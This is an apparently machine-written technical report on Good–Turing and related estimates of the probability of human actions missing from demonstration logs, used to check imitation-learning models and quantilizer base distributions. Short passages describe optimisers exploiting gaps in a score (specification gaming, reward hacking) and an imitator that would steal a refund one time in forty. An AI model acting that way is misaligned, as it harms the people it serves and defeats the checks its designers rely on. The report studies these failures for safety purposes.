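# Estimating the probability of human actions never seen in demonstration data, and using it to check an imitator

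## Why an imitator gives weight to actions no human was seen to take

Imitation learning trains a model on records of what people did, so that the model will act roughly as those people would. Suppose a help desk has logged 10,000 responses that its clerks gave to the same kind of refund request. Each logged response is a demonstration. The human distribution p gives the probability that a clerk makes any particular response. The engineers don't know p, but they have a demonstration sample of n recorded actions, which we assume for now are independent draws from p. An imitator is a model g trained on this sample to reproduce p.

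However long a log of clerks' actions is, a clerk will eventually do something sensible that isn't in it, and a model that copied the log exactly would never do it. In practice, imitators do give some probability to actions missing from the log. In the 1940s and 1950s, codebreakers and ecologists developed ways to estimate how much probability a sample has missed. Applied to human actions, such an estimate can be used to check an imitator. If people take the missing actions about 3% of the time and the imitator gives them a 20% probability, the imitator is giving them too much weight.

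### The imitator as a base distribution

An odd reply once in ten thousand matters little for a help desk, but it matters more when the imitator supplies the options for a system that searches for high scores. An ordinary optimiser takes the best-scoring action, and if the score leaves out something people care about, that action may exploit that omission. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents the quantilizer, a milder design by the institute's researcher Jessica Taylor. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, ranks the actions by expected utility, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q.

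Suppose ten replies are possible. The three with the best scores have base probabilities 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05, in order from the best, and the other seven share the remaining 0.90. A maximiser always gives the top-scoring reply, while sampling from the base distribution gives it once in a hundred times on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the three best replies, which together make up a tenth of the base distribution, and samples from them in their original proportions, so their probabilities become 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the general definition, under which an action that straddles the cut-off keeps only the part of its probability that falls within the top q. The quantilizer reproduces the base distribution at q = 1 and approaches a maximiser over the actions that distribution allows as q shrinks towards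 zero.

The top-scoring reply may be one that no clerk in the log ever made, in which case its probability of 0.01 came from the imitator alone. If real clerks would make that reply once in a million times, the quantilizer still makes it one time in ten, because dividing by q also multiplies the imitator's mistake.

MIRI suggests a base distribution that weights actions by how likely a human is to perform them, and cautions that the method depends strongly on how the designer specifies it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, and then asks where a trusted distribution is supposed to come from. The usual answer is to train a model, the imitator, on the demonstrations, because the log is too limited to draw from directly. With 10,000 records and q = 0.001, only ten records survive the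 cut, and the log has no actions for a request that differs from the logged ones.

Carey built quantilizers for three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley (901 recorded trajectories), making a one-legged robot hop (3,835) and playing video pinball (380). Each was a neural network that imitated the better-scoring recordings. One possible source of error Carey lists is that such a system has only trajectories sampled from the base distribution. The theoretical guarantees assume that the distribution itself is available.

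Developers use a similar arrangement to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer trains a model to earn a high score from a learned reward model, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, which is large when the new model often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the reference model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the supervised fine-tuned model. That model is trained to copy example answers, so it is an imitator in the sense used here. The penalty is common, but according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), some recent work leaves it out.

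### Why the answer cannot be zero

It would be convenient if an imitator gave zero probability to everything outside its log. Two facts about how engineers build imitators prevent it.

One reason an imitator gives weight to unseen actions is its training objective. Most imitators learn by minimising log loss, which is −ln g(a) when a human takes action a and the model gave that action probability g(a). The loss is 0.69 for an action given probability 0.5, 4.6 for one given 0.01, and 13.8 for one given a millionth. If a human takes even one action to which the model gave probability zero, the average loss is infinite, however well the model predicted the others.

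This argument depends on testing the model on data it has not yet trained on. The log contains no unseen actions by definition, so a model scored only on the log does best by reserving no probability for them. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that developers often train language models with a single pass over the text, so every training step uses new material and the model has to spread some probability to outcomes it has not seen. An imitator that makes many passes over a small set of demonstrations has less need to do this in training, and its reserve may shrink below what new human behaviour would justify.

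The other reason is the output layer. A typical neural network computes a score z_a for each option a and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, g(a) = exp(z_a) / Σ exp(z_b), where the sum runs over all options b. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so, rounding aside, every option has a probability above zero. So does a reply of many words, because its probability is a product of such terms.

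Engineers can cut the reserve off afterwards. Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform smoothing distribution, and they interpret the common truncation methods as attempts to remove the smoothing. But truncation also removes things people really say. After the words "My name", the language model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so a rule that keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to at least 95% stops at "is" and deletes "was". No cut-off is certain to keep every real continuation, because a real continuation can be arbitrarily rare. Truncation changes the reserve but doesn't determine what it should be.

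### How large the reserve should be

A toy version of the help desk shows the trade-off. There are five possible actions and 20 records. Clerks refunded the money 11 times, offered store credit six times and asked for a receipt three times. No record shows a clerk passing the request to a manager or paying the refund into their own account. Suppose clerks actually go to the manager 5% of the time and never steal. An action with probability 0.05 has about a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 independent draws (0.95 to the power 20), so it is not surprising that the records show no clerk going to the manager.

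Write U for the set of unseen actions, here the manager and the theft. The human missing mass, M = p(U), is the total probability that people give to them, which is 0.05. The imitator's unseen mass, W = g(U), is the total that the imitator gives to the same set. Let the imitator keep the three seen actions in fixed proportions and put all of W on the manager. Its expected log loss on a fresh human action then exceeds the best achievable with those proportions by

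M ln(M/W) + (1 − M) ln((1 − M)/(1 − W)).

| Imitator's unseen mass W | Extra loss per fresh action |
|---|---|
| 0 | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.148 |
| 0.01 | 0.041 |
| 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 0.20 | 0.094 |
| 0.50 | 0.495 |

Expected loss is lowest when W equals M, however the imitator divides probability within the seen actions and within the unseen ones. An imitator should therefore reserve some probability for unseen actions, and it is not defective merely because it sometimes takes one. The loss curve is also rather flat near its minimum, so reserving twice the correct amount adds just 0.017 per action to the expected loss, a difference that could easily go unnoticed among the other changes during training.

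### Three separate questions

M depends on how people act and on the particular log, not on the imitator. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines the same quantity as the probability that a new draw would not be in the training sample. A different log of the same length would leave out different actions and have a somewhat different M.

Checking whether W matches M means comparing a model with people. Kalai and Vempala (2023) make the corresponding point about false statements in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A language model that gives every string positive probability will produce some falsehoods, but they will be rare if their total probability is small, so we have to measure the rate. Das and Srivastava (2026) use the same two totals as this report in *Innovation*, where they call p(U) the missing mass and g(U) the innovation rate.

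An imitator can also put W on the wrong actions, even when the totals agree exactly. In the toy example, it could set W to 0.05 and split it evenly between going to the manager and stealing the money. Its extra loss would be only 0.035, less than if it reserved 0.20 and put all of it on the manager. But it would steal in one case out of forty, which clerks never do. Carey proves that if the unscored part of what people care about can be arbitrarily bad, then a strategy that gives any weight to an action with zero human probability has no lower bound on its performance.

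The Alignment Forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* gives a starker case. A human and an AI can both solve Sudoku, but the AI cannot do it the human's way, so when it learns to imitate how the human fills in the grid, it usually fails to solve the puzzle. Suppose the human solves a new puzzle. The records contain no completed grid for it, so M and W both equal 1 and match exactly, even though most of the imitator's grids are wrong.

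Das and Srivastava treat the size of W separately from which statements it falls on. In the framework they take from Kalai and Vempala, a statement counts as true if the source of the training text could have produced it. They assume that true statements are few compared with unseen ones, and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under those assumptions, with high probability, nearly all of W falls on false statements, however large or small W is.

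That conclusion doesn't carry over unchanged to help desks, because a clerk's log contains clues about which missing actions are plausible. Neural networks use such clues. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to assign probability to "home" in contexts where it has seen "house". But an imitator can also use these clues badly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal Bayesian imitator must give meaningful credence to actions its demonstrators would never take, because it cannot rule them out in a novel setting, and that an optimiser can then exploit this credence.

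### A running example

Suppose that in the full log of 10,000 responses, 300 different responses occur exactly once (singletons, N1 = 300) and 100 occur exactly twice (doubletons, N2 = 100). Together they account for 500 records, and the other 9,500 belong to responses that occur three times or more. These figures are invented for illustration. The Good–Turing estimate of M is the share of records that are singletons, 300/10,000 = 3%.

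A language model used as an imitator is trained on an enormous amount of text before it is shown any demonstrations. A response missing from the 10,000 records, such as offering to replace the item, may have occurred thousands of times in that earlier text. The model's weight on it may then rest on good evidence about how people behave, but that evidence comes from other people in other settings, whose habits need not match the clerks'. An action is therefore unseen only relative to a named sample, as in Das and Srivastava's definitions, where U contains whatever is absent from a given corpus. Outsiders can seldom use the pretraining text as the named sample because, as Das and Srivastava remark, the training data of commercial language models is rarely available. For the help desk, the named sample is the log, and both M and W refer to the responses missing from it.

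## The Good–Turing estimate of unseen probability

The help desk's engineers can't measure the human missing mass M directly, but they can estimate it well from the number of replies that occur only once. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method in the 1940s at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre (*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem*, 2023). According to *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025), the codebreakers needed to estimate probabilities in natural language.

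Good published the method in 1953, in a paper on the population frequencies of species. Ecologists sampling animals, like the codebreakers working with words, had samples much smaller than the range of things they might have contained. Fisher, Corbet and Williams had faced this problem a decade earlier, when they studied how common different species were in samples of Malayan butterflies. Statisticians still often write of "species" or "symbols" where the developer of an imitator would write of actions.

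### Leaving out one record at a time

If the engineers had one more record, they could check whether its reply was already in the log. They don't, but they can treat each existing record as the extra one. They take the first record out, search the other 9,999 for the same reply, note whether they found it, and put the record back. They then repeat this for each remaining record.

A removed reply is missing from the remaining records only if it occurred exactly once in the full log. The number of records that would have been new is therefore N1, the number of singletons, and the Good–Turing estimate of M is their share of the log, N1/n. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, presents this as leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each data point after fitting it to all the others.

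*Improved Bounds for Minimax Risk of Estimating Missing Mass* (Acharya, Bao and colleagues, 2018) uses the word "abracadabra" as a sample of 11 letters. Only the c and the d have no copy elsewhere in the word, so the Good–Turing estimate is 2/11. The next letter from the same source therefore has about an 18% chance of being one that is not in "abracadabra".

The procedure also corrects the probabilities of replies that did occur. A removed record's reply occurs exactly once among the remaining records only if that reply was a doubleton. Doubletons account for 2·N2 records, so the estimated total probability of all singletons is 2·N2/n.

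### What the estimate equals on average

The log is a random sample, so N1 would come out differently in another log of the same length. Its average value is easy to calculate. An action a with probability p(a) is a singleton if it occurs in one of the n records and in none of the other n − 1, which has probability n·p(a)(1 − p(a))^(n−1). Adding this up over all actions gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by n gives

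E[N1/n] = Σ p(a)(1 − p(a))^(n−1).

Action a is absent from a sample of m records with probability (1 − p(a))^m, and when it is absent it adds p(a) to the missing mass. The expected missing mass of m records is therefore Σ p(a)(1 − p(a))^m, which equals the sum above when m = n − 1. As Hsu notes, the Good–Turing estimate from n records is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected missing mass of n − 1 records, because each leave-one-out test compares one record with only the other n − 1.

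A log of 9,999 records misses slightly more than a log of 10,000, so on average the estimate is slightly too high. Subtracting the expected missing mass at n from the expected estimate gives the bias:

E[N1/n] − E[M] = Σ p(a)²(1 − p(a))^(n−1).

No term in this sum is negative, so the bias is at least zero. For an upper limit, we can write each term as p(a)/n multiplied by n·p(a)(1 − p(a))^(n−1). The second factor is the probability that a is a singleton, which is at most 1, and the values of p(a)/n add up to 1/n. The bias therefore lies between 0 and 1/n for any human distribution. Good's method had been in use for decades before anyone proved this. In *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017) credit the 1/n limit to McAllester and Schapire (2000), one of the first theoretical analyses.

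The bias is noticeable in small samples. If people choose evenly among ten actions and the log has 20 records, the average missing mass is 0.9²⁰, or 12.2%, and the average Good–Turing estimate is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. With 10,000 records, the bias can't exceed 0.01 percentage points.

The doubletons show that in the help desk's log it is probably much smaller than that. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, expand the expected missing mass into a series:

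E[M] = E[N1]/n − E[N2]/C(n,2) + E[N3]/C(n,3) − …

Here N3 is the number of actions that occur three times, and C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of ways to choose two records from n. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate, and the second is the main correction for its bias. With 100 doubletons in 10,000 records, the correction is 100/49,995,000, or about 0.0002 percentage points, which the engineers can ignore.

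### The estimate for the help desk

With the estimate at 3%, roughly three in every hundred future replies to this kind of request should be new to the log.

Based on the 100 doubletons, the estimated total probability of the singletons is 200/10,000, or 2%, although singletons make up 3% of the log. A reply seen once therefore has an average probability of about one in 15,000, so its share of the log, one in 10,000, is an overestimate. This happens because a very rare reply gets into the log only by luck, and once there it accounts for at least one record. An imitator that copied the log's frequencies would give these replies 1.5 times the probability they should have.

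### When every reply is different, and when none is unique

Suppose the engineers record the exact wording of 10,000 typed replies and find no two alike. Every record is a singleton, so the estimate is 100%. This is close to the truth about exact wordings, since the next reply a clerk types will almost certainly have a new wording. But M could still be slightly below 1. If clerks chose evenly among 50 million wordings, a log of 10,000 replies would have about a 37% chance of containing no repeats, and M would be 99.98%. To get a more useful estimate, the engineers would have to group wordings that amount to the same action, and the result depends heavily on how they group them.

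At the other extreme, an interface has ten buttons, and over 10,000 presses people have used nine of them hundreds of times or more each and never the tenth. There are no singletons, so the estimate is zero. M may still be above zero, because people may press the tenth button too rarely for it to have appeared in 10,000 presses. The estimate is also zero for the toy log of 20 records, which has no singletons, even though M was 5%.

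Now suppose that people press the tenth button once in 20,000 presses on average. Logs of 10,000 presses then come in three kinds.

| Presses of the tenth button in the log | Chance of such a log | True M | Good–Turing estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.005% | 0 |
| One | 30% | 0 | 0.01% |
| Two or more | 9% | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all logs, the true M and the estimate are both about 0.003%, as the bias formula requires. But the estimate is wrong in nine logs out of ten. It is zero when the button is missing from the log, and it is above zero only when the button has been pressed exactly once, in which case M is zero. Always estimating zero, whatever the log contains, would give a third of the Good–Turing estimate's average squared error.

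Ohannessian and Dahleh (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent Performance of the Good-Turing Estimator for the Missing Mass*, study when a trivial estimator of this kind, which ignores the data, can match Good–Turing. They give conditions that depend on how fast the expected missing mass shrinks as the sample grows, and explain why Good–Turing does particularly well with heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare actions together hold a substantial share of the probability. The help desk's log, with its 300 singletons, looks more heavy-tailed than the ten buttons do. An estimate of zero for the log would probably be wrong by about three percentage points.

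### How far off the estimate is likely to be

Statisticians usually measure the accuracy of such an estimate by its mean squared error, the average of (estimate − M)² over all the logs that the same people might have produced. The square root of that average, the root mean square error, is in the same units as M and is easier to interpret. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that for any human distribution the mean squared error of Good–Turing is approximately the expected value of

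(1/n) × [2·N2/n + (N1/n)(1 − N1/n)],

apart from terms that vanish faster than 1/n. The part with N1 has the same form as the sampling variance of an opinion poll in which a share N1/n of n people answer yes. The doubletons add to it.

For the help desk, 2·N2/n is 0.02 and (N1/n)(1 − N1/n) is 0.0291. Their sum, 0.0491, divided by 10,000 gives a mean squared error of about 0.0000049, so the root mean square error is about 0.22 percentage points. The engineers can reasonably take M to be 3%, give or take a few tenths of a percentage point. This is accurate enough to show that an imitator is wrong if it gives the unseen replies a total probability of 20%, but not if it gives them 3.2%. A limit with a stated level of confidence requires a further argument, because the root mean square error describes the typical error and the error from any one log may be larger.

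The calculation uses the observed N1 and N2, which are themselves subject to chance. The error can also be bounded across all possible human distributions. Rajaraman and colleagues found that in large samples the worst-case mean squared error is between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n. The lower figure comes from people who choose with equal probability among about 1.17n actions. Acharya and colleagues then proved that no distribution gives a larger error than a uniform one, so the worst-case error is about 0.608/n.

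With 10,000 records, the worst-case mean squared error of 0.608/n gives a root mean square error of 0.78 percentage points. This worst case occurs when there are about 11,700 equally likely replies, of which the log misses roughly 43%. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the worst case is about 2.5 points with 1,000 records and about 0.08 points with a million. These are absolute errors. If M is only a few thousandths of a percent, an estimate can be very close to it in percentage points and still be several times too large or too small. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can keep the relative error small for every distribution.

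No estimator can do much better than Good–Turing in the worst case. Acharya and colleagues show that for any estimator there is some distribution on which its mean squared error is at least about 0.570/n. The smallest achievable worst-case error, called the minimax risk, lies between 0.570/n and 0.608/n. At n = 10,000 these bounds correspond to root mean square errors of 0.75 and 0.78 percentage points, so even the best possible estimator would reduce the worst-case error by at most 0.03 points.

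Acharya and colleagues believe, but haven't proved, that Good–Turing isn't quite optimal. They believe this because Good–Turing does worst when all actions are equally likely, and a better estimator exists for that case. That estimator counts the distinct actions in the log, works out how many equally likely actions would best explain that count, and estimates the unseen probability as the fraction of those actions not yet seen. Its worst-case error over such even distributions is 0.570/n. The engineers would have no reason to use it, because help-desk clerks don't choose evenly among their replies.

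### Other point estimates

A limit on the worst case still leaves room for estimators that do better on particular kinds of data or that use information Good–Turing ignores. The simplest such information is the number of possible actions. Laplace's rule of succession adds one to the count of every possible action, including those with a count of zero, and then converts the counts to shares. The Krichevsky–Trofimov rule adds a half instead. If k actions are possible and d of them appear in the log, adding c to each count gives the unseen ones a total of

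c(k − d)/(n + ck).

The toy log has 20 records and contains three of the five possible actions, so Laplace's rule gives 2/25, or 8%. Adding a half gives 4.4%. Both are closer to the true 5% than the Good–Turing estimate of zero. For the ten buttons, Laplace's rule gives the untouched one about 0.01%. Once people have pressed all ten, both rules correctly give M as zero, whereas Good–Turing gives a positive estimate if any button has exactly one press.

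The rules don't work for the full help desk, because nobody knows how many replies are possible. If the log contains 1,000 different replies, Laplace's rule puts M at 3.9% when clerks have 1,450 replies to choose from, and at 98.9% when they have a million. The log is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the engineers' guess at k.

Add-constant rules nonetheless have theoretical support. Mourtada (2026), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, proves that Laplace's rule is optimal, by KL divergence over a finite set of actions, among estimators that don't depend on the desired confidence level. But Orlitsky and Suresh (2015), in *Competitive Distribution Estimation*, remark that add-constant rules, though nearly optimal in the worst case, often perform poorly in practice. An estimator tuned to the least favourable distribution loses accuracy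 on the distributions that people actually produce.

Painsky (2023), in *Generalized Good-Turing Improves Missing Mass Estimation*, stays closer to Good and Turing's approach. He places their formula in a wider family with adjustable parameters, derives an upper bound on the mean squared error of each member, and chooses the parameters that minimize the bound. When the number of possible actions has a known maximum, he finds the estimator numerically and reports a significant improvement over earlier bounds, most of which didn't take that number into account. When there is no known maximum, he gives an explicit formula whose error bound is also lower than Good–Turing's. Here the lower bound of 0.570/n still applies, so in large samples the worst-case mean squared error can't be more than about 6% below Good–Turing's.

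Replacing each expected count in Lee and Böhme's series with the observed one and keeping all the terms removes nearly all the bias, but they found that the resulting estimator varies too much from sample to sample to be practical. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, using counts from the whole sample and from smaller parts of it, and each gives a different estimator. Lee and Böhme tailor the estimator to the sample by using a genetic algorithm to look for the one with the smallest mean squared error. The algorithm repeatedly alters the best candidates found so far and keeps the improvements.

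The algorithm needs an estimate of the true distribution to score a candidate. Lee and Böhme use Good–Turing for the actions in the sample and an older formula by Anne Chao, roughly N1²/(2·N2), for the number of actions outside it. For the help desk, Chao's formula gives about 450 unseen replies. Lee and Böhme point out that their search for a replacement for Good–Turing therefore still depends on it.

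In their experiments, the search found a better estimator than Good–Turing in over 93% of runs in which the sample had at least as many records as there were possible actions. The mean squared error was about 80% of Good–Turing's, so the root mean square error was about 11% lower. With the same gain, the help desk's typical error would fall from 0.22 points to 0.20. A sample of free-text replies may have fewer records than there are possible replies, and even if it has enough, a gain of 0.02 points would rarely change a verdict on an imitator.

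An alternative from Han and colleagues tries to estimate the probability of every action, not just the total for the unseen ones. The original Good–Turing method is poorly suited to this because it estimates the probability of an action seen 4,000 times from the number of actions seen 4,001 times, which is usually zero. Practitioners therefore smooth the counts or switch to plain frequencies for common actions, choosing by hand where to switch. The estimate N1/n avoids this problem because it uses only the singletons.

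Han and colleagues treat the true probabilities as draws from an unknown distribution, called a prior. They use non-parametric maximum likelihood, which finds the prior that makes the observed counts most likely without assuming that it has any particular shape. They then estimate each action's probability as its average under that prior, given how often the action occurred. The method does assume a fixed list of k possible actions.

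They compare their method with an ideal estimator that is given the full set of true probabilities but not which action each belongs to. In the worst case, their method's KL divergence exceeds the ideal estimator's by an amount that shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. For the usual hybrid of Good–Turing and plain frequencies, the excess shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/2) when k is large. A hundredfold increase in data would divide the first excess by about 22 and the second by about 10.

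The new method also did better in most of their experiments, which included the words of *Hamlet* and surnames from the United States census. But on simulated heavy-tailed data, Good–Turing did better with small samples and became the less accurate method only as the samples grew. All these comparisons concern the whole distribution, so they don't establish how much closer the new method would bring the help desk's estimate to the true M.

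In one experiment, Han and colleagues learned a prior from the full text of *Hamlet* and used it to estimate word frequencies in 38 other Shakespeare plays from a 20% sample of each. It beat Good–Turing on 32 of the plays, and on 18 it also beat the prior learned from the play's own sample. The advantage disappeared when they applied the *Hamlet* prior to *The Lord of the Rings*. This is relevant to imitators that start from a pretrained language model, because it shows that data from another source can improve an estimate of what a small sample has missed, provided that the two sources are similar.

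## Confidence bounds on the total unseen probability

The Good–Turing estimate of the help desk's M is 3%, with a typical error of about 0.22 percentage points. To reject an imitator for giving unseen replies too much probability, the engineers need an upper limit on M and a stated chance that the limit is wrong, both of which a confidence interval provides.

Most confidence intervals are for a fixed number, such as the average height of a population, but M varies from log to log. According to Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, a 95% interval for M means that if the engineers collected many logs and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the value of M for the log they came from.

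### A bound that holds for every human distribution

The most cautious interval assumes only that the records are independent draws from one distribution. McAllester and Schapire published the first one for Good–Turing in 2000, and it was too wide to be of practical use. For 10,000 records, their formula gives the estimate plus or minus 79 percentage points. McAllester and Ortiz supplied better inequalities in 2003. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* combines the two papers' results into a simple bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

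|M − N1/n| ≤ 1/n + 2.42·√(ln(4/γ)/n).

Here γ is the chance of error that the engineers will accept. With n = 10,000 and γ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 5.1 percentage points, so M lies between 0 and 8.1%.

The proof links M to N1/n through their averages over all possible logs. First, M stays close to its own average. M is the sum of the absent actions' probabilities. If one action is absent, others fill its place in the log, so they are less likely to be absent. The sum therefore varies no more than it would if the absences were independent, and the chance that M exceeds its average by more than ε is at most e^(−nε²). Berend and Kontorovich, in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012), prove a slightly stronger limit, e^(−1.92nε²), on the chance that M falls below its average by that much. For the help desk, this step allows a gap of 2.1 points between M and its average.

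The average of M and the average of N1/n differ by at most 1/n, as the previous section showed, which adds 0.01 points. The last step bounds the distance between N1/n and its average. Changing one record changes N1 by at most two, as when a singleton's record becomes a copy of another singleton. McDiarmid's inequality shows that a quantity that depends so little on any one record is rarely far from its average. This step adds another 3.0 points.

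The interval is wide because the last step assumes that changing any single record could change N1 by two. In the help desk's log, 95% of the records belong to replies that occur at least three times. Altering one of these records changes N1 by at most one, and usually not at all.

The engineers would need about 257,000 demonstrations to get within one percentage point at 95% confidence. They would need only about 122,000 if they combined Chebyshev's inequality with the worst-case mean squared error of 0.608/n that Acharya and colleagues established for large samples. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of an error larger than t is at most the mean squared error divided by t², so 10,000 demonstrations would give a bound of about 3.5 points at the same confidence. Above roughly 98% confidence, the Chebyshev method needs more demonstrations than the first, because its bound grows much faster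 as γ, the allowed chance of exceeding the bound, shrinks.

An engineer who worries only that an imitator gives too much weight to unseen replies needs just the upper limit. Applying the three steps only to the upper limit gives M ≤ 7.6%. Kalai and Vempala also derive a lower limit of N1/n − 1/n − 2.14·√(ln(2/γ)/n). This is below zero for the help desk, so it doesn't show that any possible replies are missing from the log.

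Other bounds make more use of the counts in the log. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017) gives a bound whose width depends on the number of singletons, doubletons and distinct actions. If the log contains 1,000 different replies, this bound puts M between 2.2% and 4.8% with 95% confidence. It holds for any human distribution, but it assumes that the number of records is random and follows a Poisson distribution. This assumption could suit a log of everything clerks did in a month better than a log that stopped at exactly 10,000 records. For a fixed number of records, Chang and colleagues quote a bound by Favaro and Naulet (2024), which gives 0 to 8.5% for the same log, no improvement on the simple formula.

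### An interval from the normal approximation

A narrower interval comes from assuming that the error N1/n − M follows a bell curve. Warren Esty gave conditions for this in 1983, along with an estimate of the variance:

[N1(1 − N1/n) + 2·N2]/n².

This expression also describes the mean squared error of Good–Turing. For the help desk, its square root is 0.22 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 3% ± 0.43 points, or 2.6% to 3.4%. The interval is less than a tenth as wide as the simple distribution-free one, but its coverage is only approximately 95%, and in some cases is very far from it.

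Esty's interval can be too narrow at the extremes. When all 10,000 typed replies have different wordings, N1 equals n and N2 is zero, so Esty's variance is zero and the interval contains only 100%. Yet M could be 99.98%, as in the earlier example with 50 million wordings. A variant that leaves out the N1²/n² term, which Chang and colleagues call the Normal interval, gives 98% to 100% instead. In their simulations, it was usually a little wider than Esty's and contained the true M more often, sometimes much more often. For the help desk, the two intervals are almost identical.

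Both intervals shrink to the single value zero when the log has no singletons or doubletons. The toy log of 20 records has neither, so the Normal interval puts M at exactly zero, although its true value is 5%. With so few rare actions, a Poisson distribution describes the number of singletons better than a Normal distribution. The corresponding Poisson interval never shrinks to a point. When there are no singletons, it runs from zero to about 3.7/n, or 18% for the toy log.

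The ten-button interface, with the same figures as before, shows how badly both intervals can do.

| Presses of the tenth button in the log | Chance of such a log | True M | Normal interval | Poisson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 0.005% | 0 only: misses M | 0 to 0.037%: contains M |
| One | 30% | 0 | 0 to 0.030%: contains M | 0.0003% to 0.056%: misses M |
| Two or more | 9% | 0 | contains M | contains M |

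The Normal interval contains M in only 39% of logs and the Poisson interval in 70%, although both are nominally 95% intervals. The Poisson interval misses M only when M is zero and the interval's lower limit is above zero. Its upper limit is never too low here, so these misses don't matter to an engineer who needs an upper limit.

Chang and colleagues tested such intervals more widely, simulating 5,000 samples for each of many combinations of sample size and distribution. They also tried a rule that uses the Poisson interval when N1 + 2·N2 is below four and the Normal interval otherwise. For the help desk, N1 + 2·N2 is 500, so the Normal interval applies.

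The tests used three main kinds of distribution. When all outcomes were equally likely, the Normal interval generally did well, even though the theorems behind it don't strictly apply to a fixed list of outcomes. In geometric distributions, where each outcome's probability is a constant multiple of the previous one's, the Normal interval was better when probabilities fell slowly (a multiple of 0.9) and the Poisson interval was better when they fell steeply (0.1). With heavy-tailed Pareto distributions, the Normal interval's success rate approached 95% as the samples grew, and it did so faster when the tail was heavier.

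The switching rule performed well in almost all the simulations. The distribution-free intervals were much wider and contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, so they were wider than their stated confidence required. Simulations can't cover every distribution, though, and the switching rule would also fail in the ten-button example, because with at most one singleton or doubleton it chooses the Poisson interval, which is wrong 30% of the time. An engineer with hundreds of singletons can reasonably rely on the Normal interval, but one with two or three should use the Poisson upper limit or collect more data.

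### Counting novel actions in fresh data

The engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by recording more human replies. Once they close the log, the set U of unseen replies is fixed, even though nobody can list it, and each fresh reply falls in U with probability exactly M. Among m fresh replies, the number that don't occur in the log follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability M. The engineers can analyze this held-out novelty count without any theory of rare events.

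The engineers must compare each fresh reply only with the original log. If a clerk offers to replace the item and the log contains no such offer, the reply counts as new. If another clerk makes the same offer an hour later, it counts as new again, because M is the probability that a reply falls in U, and U hasn't changed.

Suppose 60 of 2,000 fresh replies are new. The estimate is 3%, and the exact 95% binomial confidence interval is roughly 2.3% to 3.8%. If the engineers need only an upper limit, they can use the one-sided 95% bound, which is about 3.7%. If none of m fresh replies is new, the rule of three gives an upper limit on M of about 3/m, or 0.15% for 2,000 replies.

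This interval is wider than the Normal interval from the full log, but its confidence level holds for every human distribution. If M is near 3%, about 1,100 fresh replies are enough for an error of one percentage point either way, and about 9,600 are enough whatever M is, while the distribution-free bound needs 257,000 demonstrations. That bound has to account for random variation in both M and the singletons, whereas in the held-out count M is fixed and only the fresh replies vary.

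If new data is expensive, the engineers can set aside 2,000 of their 10,000 records at random and treat the other 8,000 as the log. The count then measures M for the smaller log. Putting the 2,000 records back can only remove replies from U, so an upper limit on M for the 8,000 records also holds for all 10,000. A lower limit for the 8,000 may not hold for all 10,000.

Chang and colleagues use a held-out count to test whether two accounts on X, formerly Twitter, have the same author. They compute a 95% interval for M from one sample of words, then check whether the share of new words in a second sample falls inside it. They do the same for words that occur once, twice and so on in the first sample.

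As a baseline, Chang and colleagues randomly split the words of the singer Ariana Grande (52,647 words) and the television host Jimmy Fallon (36,365 words) into two parts each. Most of the shares fell inside the intervals, as they should when both parts have the same author. The main exception was the share of entirely new words, which was too high. They suggest that this may be because people on X discuss some topics only for a short time. Clerks' replies could bunch together in the same way if a faulty product led to a week of unusual complaints.

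The engineers' comparison also leaves out the sampling error in the second sample. For the help desk, the Normal interval is 3% ± 0.44 points, while the share of new replies in a second sample of 2,000 has a standard error of 0.38 points. Even if nothing about the clerks had changed, that share would fall outside the interval about a third of the time. A fair comparison combines both errors, which gives a margin of about 0.86 points for the difference between the two estimates.

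### When hardly any records repeat

Good–Turing bounds can be weak for a small log in which nearly every action is different. Roos, Grünwald and colleagues (2006), in *Generalization to Unseen Cases*, derive a lower limit on M for this case from the number of repetitions, meaning records that duplicate an earlier one. They consider the n most likely actions, because a log of n records can contain at most n different actions. If those n actions held much of the total probability, the log would probably contain many repetitions. Very few repetitions are therefore evidence that the n most likely actions hold little of the total probability, and the actions in the log can't hold more than those n do.

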